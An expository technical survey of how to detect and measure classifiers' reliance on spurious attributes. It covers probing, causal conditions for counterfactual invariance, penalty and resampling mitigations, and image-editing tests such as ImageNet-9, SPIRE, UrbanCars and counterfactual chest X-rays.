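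Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use features of the main task even when the attribute's own features are enough to predict it perfectly. Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Under mild conditions, long training with a common loss leads to the same boundary when a straight line can separate the classes.

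A small example shows how it happens. Give each image two features, one for the background and one for the bird, with positive values for water and waterbirds:

| Group | Background feature | Bird feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1 | 1 |
| Landbirds on land | −1 | −1 |
| Landbirds on water | 3 | −1 |
| Waterbirds on land | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the background feature alone identifies the background every time. A probe that uses only this feature has a boundary at a distance of 1 from the nearest images, those with the usual pairing. A probe that adds the two features with equal weight is also right every time, and its boundary is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, from all four groups. Max-margin training therefore produces the second probe, which uses the bird feature as much as the background feature.

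Some methods use a probe to remove an attribute from the features. Amnesic probing repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses, then checks whether the main classifier becomes less accurate. A drop in accuracy is taken as evidence that the classifier used the attribute. But if a probe trained to detect the background of a bird photo also uses the bird, deleting its direction removes information about the bird too, which can itself lower accuracy.

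Kumar and colleagues tested the removal step on classifiers they had trained on examples with only one value of the attribute, so there was no correlation to learn. On synthetic sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the spurious attribute was sentence length, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every strength of correlation they tried. The pattern was similar on three datasets of real text. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the attribute. Stopping the removal early didn't help. In one case, by the time accuracy started to drop, $\Delta\text{Prob}$ had risen to about 25%, so the procedure had made the classifier more reliant on sentence length.

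They could calculate $\Delta\text{Prob}$ there because it was easy to change the length of a synthetic sentence. For real text they used a substitute based on accuracy, the spuriousness score:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}_*(S_{\min})}\,\right|$$

Here $S_{\min}$ contains all the minority examples, $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is the accuracy of the classifier under test, and $\mathrm{Acc}_*$ is the accuracy of a clean classifier trained on examples with a single value of the attribute. The comparison corrects for minority examples that are hard for any classifier, so C would score close to zero if the clean classifier also had low accuracy on the poor photographs. On the synthetic sentences, the score and $\Delta\text{Prob}$ had a correlation of 0.83.

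However, the score can't replace edited pairs in cases like D's. If the clean classifier is right on 90% of the minority images, D scores zero despite its 20% flip rate. If the clean classifier is B, D scores 0.06, but only because D is more accurate than B on those images and the score uses an absolute value, which treats better results as spurious too.

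## How invariance relates to group accuracy and to performance under shift

Measuring a flip rate requires both members of each counterfactual pair, but ordinary data contain only one. Veitch and colleagues showed that an invariant model's outputs on ordinary data must satisfy a statistical condition, which an analyst can check without the missing member. The condition depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

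### Two causal directions and two sources of correlation

In one of their examples, a model reads a product review and predicts whether shoppers will vote it helpful. Shoppers read the review before they vote, so the text causes the label. The spurious attribute is the review's sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.

In the other example, a model predicts the star rating that goes with a film review. The reviewer's opinion comes first and the text expresses it, so the label causes the text. This is called the anti-causal direction. The spurious attribute is the film's genre, and a stress test might replace Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romance actor. Bird photographs are anti-causal too, because the type of bird determines what the picture looks like.

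In either direction, the attribute and the label can be correlated even though neither causes the other. This can arise from confounding, in which a third factor influences both. For example, books may get more positive reviews than clothes, and book buyers may be more likely to vote a review helpful. Positive reviews would then get more "helpful" votes even if sentiment had no effect on how readers vote.

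The other way is selection, in which an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both its label and its attribute. Suppose 20 of 100 horror films and 20 of 100 romantic comedies are excellent, and a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only the excellent horror films do, every horror film in the dataset is excellent, compared with about a fifth of the romantic comedies.

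Sentiment can also affect helpfulness through the text, as when an enthusiastic reviewer writes more. Veitch and colleagues call a correlation purely spurious if nothing like this happens. Write $X_Z^{\perp}$ for the part of the input that the attribute $Z$ does not affect, and $A \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid C$ for "$A$ and $B$ are independent among examples with the same $C$". The correlation is purely spurious if

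$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z,$$

so that for anyone who knows $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label $Y$.

### The condition that an invariant model satisfies

An invariant model uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$, so its output can be related to $Z$ only as far as $X_Z^{\perp}$ is. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues follows from this and the causal structure:

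| Causal direction | Source of the correlation | If $f$ is invariant, then |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding, selection or both | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Input causes label | Confounding only | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z$ |
| Input causes label | Selection only, and the correlation is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z \mid Y$ |

The conditional version applies to birds because a bird's appearance and the background are related only through the type of bird, so they are unrelated within one type. With two classes and the predicted label as the output, the condition means that accuracy is the same in both groups of each class, which is the main link between invariance and group accuracy.

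The marginal condition, $f(X) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z$, would be a poor requirement for a bird classifier. On the invented test set, it would force the classifier to predict "waterbird" equally often on water, where 95% of the birds are waterbirds, and on land, where 5% are. Even a classifier that recognised every bird would have to mislabel 45% of the images to satisfy the condition.

For helpfulness votes with confounding, the conditional version goes wrong. Suppose half of all reviews are well written, whatever their sentiment, and a review gets helpful votes if it is well written or about a book. Books account for 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. A model that predicts "helpful" for exactly the well-written reviews ignores sentiment and predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But it correctly labels only 56% of the helpful positive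 reviews, because many of those got their votes for being about books, compared with 83% of the helpful negative ones. Its worst-group accuracy is 56%, and the gap of nearly 28 points between the two groups is not caused by reliance on sentiment.

When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as race or sex, these conditions are standard fairness criteria. The marginal condition is demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions across groups), and the conditional one is equalised odds (equal error rates across groups within each class). Invariance is counterfactual fairness, which means that a person would have received the same prediction if their protected attribute had been different. Counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on the causal structure. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*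 (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds structures in which it corresponds to calibration, meaning that a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) points out that, in general, neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity implies the other.

### Why satisfying the condition does not prove invariance

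Classifier D isn't invariant, but it satisfies the conditional version exactly, because it labels 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds "waterbird" on either background. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can meet the condition without being invariant. They add that the condition can also hold by accident if the training data lack some values of the attribute, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of the attribute and the input.

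*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant model with two possible outputs changes its answer when the attribute changes. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, one coin is the attribute, and the model outputs 1 exactly when the coins differ. The output is independent of the attribute, but turning over the attribute coin always changes the output.

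Their algebra also shows what does set a limit. Suppose a classifier labels a share $p$ of waterbirds "landbird", the same share on each background, and let $\lambda$ be the share that it labels "landbird" on both. Then

$$P(\text{same answer on both backgrounds}) = 1 - 2p + 2\lambda, \qquad \max(0,\, 2p - 1) \le \lambda \le p.$$

Ordinary data determine $p$ but not $\lambda$. If $p$ is 0.5, as with the coins, the probability that an answer stays the same can be anything from 0 to 1. For D, $p$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0, so 80% of its answers stay the same. This is the lowest share that its accuracy allows, whereas independence alone sets no minimum.

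Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost never be invariant. This matters less in practice than it may seem to, because a classifier that changed even one answer in a million would not count as invariant. A related result with more practical importance is that, for almost all discrete causal models, invariant functions can use only inputs that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects every input, the only invariant predictor is a constant, like classifier E. This may be the normal case in fairness problems, because many researchers argue that race or sex influences nearly everything on record about a person.

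Anthis and Veitch reach the opposite conclusion, proving that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to the matching group standard in suitable causal structures. The two papers are consistent because Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, while D and the coins both depend on such cancellation. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. This defence seems weaker for a network trained to satisfy the condition, since training rewards any way of equalising the outputs, including cancellation.

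A classifier can also be invariant and still violate the conditional version, as Classifier C does because the photographs of waterbirds on land are poor. The theorem assumes that, within a class, nothing else connects the background with the look of the bird, and Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation. If a common cause connects them, forcing a model to satisfy the condition discards more information than necessary. For example, C could satisfy it by getting worse at waterbirds on water.

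Fawkes and Evans extend Theorem 3.2 to more general causal graphs and remove the need for a discrete attribute. They also distinguish invariance of each output from distributional invariance, in which only the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses this distinction in a method that quantifies invariance in trained models.

### What happens when the correlation shifts

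The practical case for invariance is that a model that ignores the background should still work when the usual backgrounds change. Veitch and colleagues make this precise in Theorem 4.2 for distributions they call causally compatible. These have the same causal graph and the same proportions of each label, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links the attribute to the label.

Take the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, where loss means squared error or cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicted probabilities). The theorem states that it is also the best invariant model on every causally compatible distribution, provided that one of the following holds:

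- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the correlation is purely spurious.
- The input causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the correlation is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect simply adds to that of the input: $Y = g(X_Z^{\perp}) + \tilde{g}(U) + \xi$, where $U$ is the confounder and $\xi$ is noise that averages zero for every value of $X_Z^{\perp}$.

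The proof for birds takes one line of Bayes' rule. The best invariant model predicts

$$P(y \mid x_Z^{\perp}) = \frac{P(x_Z^{\perp} \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x_Z^{\perp} \mid y')\,P(y')},$$

and a new mix of backgrounds changes neither what waterbirds look like nor how common they are. The extra assumption about addition is needed because a confounder could otherwise change what the text means for the label. If book buyers find jokes in a review helpful and clothes buyers find them annoying, a site that moves from books to clothes reverses the value of a joke. No model trained on the old site could anticipate that.

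The theorem compares invariant models only with each other, so a model like A may still do better than all of them on a particular distribution. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a complementary result for data pooled from several sources, such as hospitals, where the relation between source and label later changes. The paper states conditions under which an invariant model's expected loss stays constant through such a change, again with the label proportions fixed.

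If a bird classifier is equally accurate on both backgrounds within each class, its average accuracy is $\sum_y P(y)\,\mathrm{acc}_y$, which doesn't depend on the backgrounds. This argument needs only equal group accuracies, which D also has. D scores 90% however the backgrounds are mixed, so robustness to a changed correlation does not require invariance. But D is not protected against changes within the groups. If next year's birds were all of the kind on which D follows the background, D would behave exactly like A.

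Anthis and Veitch tested a theorem of the same type on census income data with a simulated protected attribute. They created biased training sets and compared an ordinary predictor with a counterfactually fair one, which averages the ordinary predictor's outputs over both values of the attribute. When the bias came from selection on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased target (86.6% against 85.7%), where it matched a predictor trained on the target itself. When the bias came from errors in the labels, the fair predictor was again more accurate on the target (82.0% against 80.3%), but it stayed nearly 5 points below a predictor trained on the target. Their theorem gives no guarantee for that case, because ignoring an attribute does not correct wrong labels.

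### When invariance costs accuracy

An invariant model gives up the accuracy that the correlation would have provided while it held, as B does compared with A. This may be acceptable if the model does well in the worst case. Theorem 4.4 of Veitch and colleagues addresses whether the best invariant model is minimax, meaning that its highest loss across the causally compatible distributions is the lowest of any model.

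The best counterfactually invariant predictor is not minimax in general, but it is if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the correlation is purely spurious, and every attribute value that occurs does so with more than one label. The idea of the proof is that any model that benefits from using the attribute does so on certain combinations of attribute and label. Selecting more examples with the opposite label produces a compatible distribution on which that model does worse than the invariant one.

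For accuracy instead of loss, the worst case on bird images is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\min_a \mathrm{acc}_{(y,a)},$$

because the backgrounds within each class can shift entirely to the less favourable one but the classes keep their proportions. This is never below worst-group accuracy. It comes to 0% for A, 85% for B and 90% for D. D's lead over B doesn't contradict the theorem, because D is better at recognising birds. Its answer depends on the background for 20% of images, and a coin toss on those would also give 80% + 10% = 90% without using the background.

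The exception is features that change with the attribute and also help predict the label. Veitch and colleagues give an abstract example in which the input is 1 only if both the label and the attribute are 1. In a bird version, the only visible clue would be a wake, which appears behind every waterbird on water and nowhere else. Moving the bird to land would remove the wake, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it and guess, which gives 50% accuracy on the invented test set. A classifier that labels a bird with a wake "waterbird" and everything else "landbird" gets 975 of the 1,000 images right. If the correlation reversed, with only 25 waterbirds on water and 475 on land, it would still get 525 right. Using the wake never does worse than guessing under any mix of backgrounds, so here invariance lowers accuracy without improving robustness.

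### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues train models towards invariance without counterfactual pairs by penalising violations of the conditions in Theorem 3.2. They measure these violations with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that, with a suitable setting, is zero only if they are the same. The marginal penalty compares the model's outputs for the two values of the attribute. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each class and adds the results. They fine-tuned the language model BERT with each penalty at strengths from 0 to 128.

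One experiment added an artificial attribute to Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words such as "the". The label was whether the reviewer gave at least four stars, and it matched the suffix in 30% of the 13,315 training reviews. Swapping the suffixes produced perfect counterfactual pairs. Because the rating causes the text, the conditional penalty is the appropriate one under the theory. It reduced the flip rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced the flip rate to 2.8% at best, and it made the predicted probabilities nearly invariant only when accuracy was very low.

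They also tested a more natural attribute, sentiment, as indicated by the star rating. In the anti-causal task, the model trained on 157,616 reviews to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". In the causal task, it trained on 58,393 reviews to predict whether a review was helpful. They made imperfect counterfactuals by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the task's causal structure reduced the change in predicted probability. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

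Veitch and colleagues then varied the correlation in the test data. Label and sentiment agreed in 30% of training reviews. As that share rose in the test data, the accuracy of the unpenalised models dropped sharply, and on the causal task it was below chance when the share reached 80%. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy but, as expected, did somewhat worse under the training correlation. The causal test is rather artificial, though, because the correlation was controlled by setting different thresholds of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews. Changing the correlation therefore also changed which reviews counted as helpful.

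The last experiment measured worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious attribute. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and lowered average accuracy slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label, as classifier E does.

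Later work has extended the penalties. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces a penalty for conditional invariance that doesn't require splitting the data by label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies MMD to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may favour long ones. Length takes too many values for a simple comparison, so the method sorts answers into bins by length and penalises differences between the scores in every pair of bins.

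### Penalties compared with balanced data

Resampling, which did well in earlier comparisons of worst-group accuracy, also removes the correlation between label and attribute from the training data. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether resampling works also depends on the causal structure.

Balancing the groups works well for a purely spurious, anti-causal task. In one experiment, networks were trained to tell small digits from large ones in images where coloured noise was strongly correlated with the label. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% and overall accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% on test data without the correlation.

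When the input causes the label, balancing can introduce a new correlation. In the example of helpfulness votes, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were well written. Balancing makes helpful votes equally common for both sentiments by favouring negative reviews with helpful votes, most of which are well written. Afterwards, 42% of positive reviews and 63% of negative ones are well written, so sentiment is now correlated with quality. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend the marginal penalty without balancing for such tasks. In their test on Amazon reviews, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% but lowered accuracy on the training distribution from 65.8% to 57.4%. That drop doesn't by itself show that balancing gave a poor model, since part of the 65.8% came from using the artificial attribute.

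Balancing also failed when the digits contained another, unbalanced spurious attribute, and when the colour of the noise depended on the label and the attribute together. In the second case, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

The comparison by Tan and colleagues is less favourable to penalties. They trained text classifiers on data from two sources, with positive labels four times as common in one source as in the other, and tested them with the ratio reversed. The tasks were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting death from hospital records, and detecting hate speech. The table gives the worst-group accuracy they report for some of the 18 methods.

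| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| MMD | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

MMD was barely better than ERM, and resampling was best. MMD usually compares sources without regard to the label, so it may have been the wrong penalty for these tasks. But CDANN, which does account for the label, averaged only 56%.

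Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio in the test data ($R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97). This should not happen if their groups combined label and source, because changing the mix of groups leaves the accuracy within each group unchanged. They probably took the lowest accuracy over sources or over classes alone. Each of those accuracies is a weighted average of two group accuracies, which would explain most of the near-linear relation.

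It could also partly explain why the penalties did poorly. Tan and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. If those data had the same correlation as the training data and were grouped only by source, this choice would have favoured models that exploit the source, just as dividing the invented test set by background alone hid classifier A's reliance. This would affect resampling less, because resampling removes the correlation before training, whatever settings the researchers choose.

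## Measuring reliance by editing images

An analyst can check group accuracies and the independence conditions on ordinary photographs, but classifier D passes both checks even though a fifth of its answers depend on the background. To detect this dependence, someone has to make the second photograph of each pair. One way is to cut the object out and paste it onto another scene, as in Waterbirds. *ExMap* (2024) only deletes the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images. Other researchers add or remove one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and some use an image generator to fill the hole or to produce the whole edited picture.

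### Random backgrounds on ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and insects. They cut out each object with a standard segmentation algorithm and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In a version called Mixed-Same, the new background comes from the same class, so a dog appears on the background of another dog photograph. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class. The background gap is a network's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

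| Network | Trained on | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | All of ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | All of ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

Mixed-Same is a control, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet loses nearly 14 points of accuracy between the original images and Mixed-Same, even though the new backgrounds suit the class. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original images would have given a gap of 19.9 points, instead of the 6.0 points between Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Same.

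Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained on the nine classes. Within each set, ranking by accuracy on the original images gives the same order as ranking by background gap, except that the top two change places. Between the two sets, accuracy does not predict the gap. The two ResNet-50s in the table are within 0.1 points of each other on the original images, but one has more than twice the background gap of the other. The cause is unclear, since training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and using more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

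The most effective remedy tested was training on Mixed-Rand itself. The resulting network was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the original images, and its background gap was close to zero. But it was less accurate on the original images, so accuracy on those images and the background gap rank the two networks in opposite orders.

The background gap is a difference between accuracies, so it can miss changes that cancel, as $u - v$ does. It is also an average over random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the classifier name the background's class. A measure of reliance therefore depends heavily on which replacement backgrounds the analyst uses.

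### Backgrounds at increasing distance from the object

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the background against which an object appeared. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and used a generative network to fill the holes, with people supervising the results. This gave them 1,137 empty scenes, into which they pasted objects from 918 classes. They then ordered the combinations by how dissimilar the pasted object's class was to the original object's class.

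Xiao and colleagues had deliberately avoided filling holes this way. A generator trained on many images of flowers may fill a hole in a flower with an insect, which puts back the object the edit was meant to remove. On average, the six main models of Bersch and colleagues identified the missing object in 13.3% of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Most of this accuracy probably comes from informative scenery, but traces of the object could contribute.

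Accuracy fell in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar combinations. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a grid of patches) and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Their baseline accuracy varied widely, and even the most accurate ones declined. The study compares each model with itself at different levels of similarity and does not rank mitigation methods.

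Bersch and colleagues calculated the distance scale from the last-layer weights of ten image classifiers, so two classes are close if classifiers represent them similarly. The decline in accuracy also appeared with scales based on several independently trained vision networks, but not with scales based on a dictionary-like taxonomy or on CLIP's text representations. It therefore concerns visual similarity as classifiers represent it, and may not hold for similarity of meaning. Although accuracy fell with distance overall, it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings than natural ones.

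### Removing and adding objects

The attribute can also be another object in the scene. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studies this case by applying a method called SPIRE to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. SPIRE removes a person by covering them with a grey box or by filling in their outline with a generative network. It adds a person by pasting one in from another photograph.

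The main example is a network that detects tennis rackets. Covering the people in photographs that showed both rackets and people changed its prediction 63% of the time. The network recognised 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without, a gap of 45.4 points. The 63% comes from comparing each photograph with its edited copy, whereas the 45.4-point gap compares different photographs, as group accuracies do.

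The two figures can be checked against each other. If the photographs with and without people were otherwise alike, $u + v$ would be 63% and $u - v$ would be 45.4%, so $u$ would be about 54% and $v$ about 9%. Covering the people would then have made the network detect a racket it had missed in 9% of the photographs, which seems high. The grey boxes themselves may have changed some predictions, or rackets photographed without people may be easier to see.

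SPIRE can also search for shortcuts. Among roughly 2,700 pairs of objects, Plumb and colleagues found 29 for which removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs were hardly correlated in the training data. For instance, people appear in 54% of photographs with a toothbrush and 54% of all photographs. Other pairs, such as ties and cats, were negatively correlated. In separate experiments with controlled correlations, even a strong correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy for 5 of 13 pairs. A correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it.

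To reduce reliance, SPIRE adds edited images to the training set until the two objects are independent. It also tries to make the grey boxes equally common with and without the target object, so that the network can't use them as a new shortcut. The table compares SPIRE with Feature Splitting, an earlier method. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall (the share of targets that the network finds). In the balanced mix, the spurious object is equally common with and without the target. The recall gap is the difference in accuracy on targets with and without the spurious object, and the hallucination gap is the same difference on images without the target.

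| Task | Method | Average precision, original mix | Average precision, balanced mix | Change in recall gap | Change in hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 29 object pairs | ERM | 64.1 | 46.2 | | |
| | SPIRE | 63.7 | 47.3 | −14.2% | −28.1% |
| | Feature Splitting | 62.5 | 44.7 | +9.7% | +25.7% |
| Runway or street (airplanes) | ERM | 95.0 | 48.9 | | |
| | SPIRE | 92.8 | 83.2 | −82.1% | −75.5% |
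| | Feature Splitting | 93.7 | 47.8 | −11.5% | +3.7% |
| Skin lesions (coloured stickers) | ERM | 78.3 | 71.0 | | |
| | SPIRE | 78.8 | 76.4 | −20.5% | −39.0% |
| | Feature Splitting | 70.7 | 68.0 | −31.3% | −61.0% |

For tennis rackets alone, SPIRE reduced the recall gap by 31.4% and the hallucination gap by 25.0%, while balanced average precision rose by 0.6 points. Both gaps are averaged over many decision thresholds, so these percentages don't mean that the original 45.4 points fell by a third.

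On the first two tasks, the gaps and the balanced mix both put SPIRE first, while the original mix puts ERM first. On skin lesions the measures conflict. Feature Splitting shrank both gaps the most but had the lowest average precision on either mix. Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen: a method can close a gap completely by making the network as bad on the easy images as on the hard ones. (They also had to use edited images for part of the skin lesion test, because few malignant lesions had stickers.)

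Apart from that exception, all the gaps in the table come from unedited photographs. Plumb and colleagues preferred these for judging mitigation because a network trained on images with grey boxes can learn to do well on a test made with grey boxes. They treat flip rates after training as a sanity check. This precaution is sensible, but it means their main evidence for SPIRE's success measures group accuracy and only indirectly reflects reliance.

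### Two shortcuts in the same image

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study what happens when a dataset has more than one shortcut. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The supplement (2023) lists 4,000 training images per class, so neither the background nor the object matches the car in only about ten images per class.

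Li and colleagues consider worst-group accuracy inadequate here because it mostly reflects those rare images. They instead measure how far accuracy falls from its average under the training mix when only the background is unusual (the background gap), when only the object is unusual (the object gap), and when both are. They find that many existing methods reduce reliance on one shortcut but increase reliance on the other.

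The earlier arithmetic for classifiers A and B shows how this can happen. Suppose the car's shape identifies its class correctly 85% of the time, independently of the shortcuts. Each shortcut favours its class by 19 to 1, while the shape favours its class by about 5.7 to 1. The rule with the best average accuracy therefore follows the background and the object when they agree, because they outweigh the shape, and follows the shape when they disagree, because they cancel out. If someone balances the training data so that the background carries no information, the object still outweighs the shape, so the best rule always follows the object.

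| Accuracy | Both usual | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual | Average, original training mix | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule using both shortcuts | 100% | 85% | 85% | 0% | 98.3% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Rule after balancing the background | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% | −5 | 95 |

Balancing removed the background gap, but the object gap rose from 13 points to 95. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 0%, so it did not reflect either change. On the original mix, switching the object changes 18.5% of the first rule's answers and all of the second's. The object's effect on the log-odds is 5.9 under both rules, so the object became decisive because the competing shortcut was removed, not because the learner treated the object as stronger evidence. The reverse effect is consistent with this explanation. *MiMu* (2025) reports, based on test performance,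 that a model relied less on the background when its training images also contained a watermark shortcut.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. To test whether models rely on it, they laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, so that each original and its edited copy differ only in the watermark.

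| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy, all images | Rise in mean probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy, carton images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | 7.56 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 60.1% | −17.3 | 4.91 | +52 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | 1.92 | +22 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | 1.20 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | 0.01 | +12 |

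These differences barely show up in ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50 and CLIP are within half a point on clean images, but the watermark lowers ResNet-50's accuracy six times as much as CLIP's. Not all of ResNet-50's loss comes from the shortcut. Its mean probability for "carton" rises by less than 8 points while its accuracy falls by nearly 27, so the watermark probably also hides part of the object. CLIP's mean probability for "carton" hardly changes.

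The second row is an example of a remedy for one shortcut making another worse. Training on restyled images, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, raised the carton gain from 40 points to 52. But this is weaker evidence than the name "Whac-A-Mole" suggests. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 12-point difference is about six images, and the other two measures of watermark reliance moved in the opposite direction.

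### Letting the classifier determine the edit

All these studies choose the edit first and then check the prediction. The reverse is to find an edit that changes the prediction and then examine what it altered. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) uses a simple version of this, which divides each image into segments, edits them and counts how often each kind of segment is responsible for a change in the predicted class. On handwritten digits whose background colour indicated the label, the background was responsible in 100% of cases for every digit.

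A generator can make the edit without predefined segments. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this to chest X-rays. They trained one classifier with ERM and another with Group DRO, then trained a generator for each to turn images of sick patients into images that the classifier would call healthy, and vice versa, with as little change as possible. If the generator removes a pacemaker and leaves the lungs alone, the classifier was probably using the pacemaker. To automate this judgement, they trained a separate detector $d$ to recognise the artefact and defined the Spurious Correlation Latching Score as

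$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x_{\text{cf}})|,$$

where $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the generated image. A high score means that changing the classifier's mind also changed the artefact.

In the first dataset the artefact was a black dot added to most images of pneumonia, and in the second it was real medical devices, which appeared in most images of fluid around the lungs. The score was 0.80 for ERM and 0.12 for Group DRO on the first dataset, and 0.76 and 0.22 on the second. Group DRO was also more accurate on the minority groups, and the two classifiers were about equally accurate on the majority groups. Minority-group accuracy and the score gave the same ranking, though two measures can easily agree when there are only two methods to rank.

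The score depends on the generator as well as the classifier. The generator is trained partly to produce images that resemble those of real healthy patients, most of whom have no artefact. This pushes it towards removing the artefact whether or not the classifier relies on it. The effect applies equally to both classifiers, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Errors by the detector also affect the score. It perfectly separated images with black dots from those without, but its area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was only 0.82 for the medical devices.

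A low score doesn't establish invariance either. If a classifier relies heavily on the lungs and slightly on the pacemaker, the smallest edit that changes its answer may affect only the lungs, even though removing the pacemaker directly would reveal some reliance on it.

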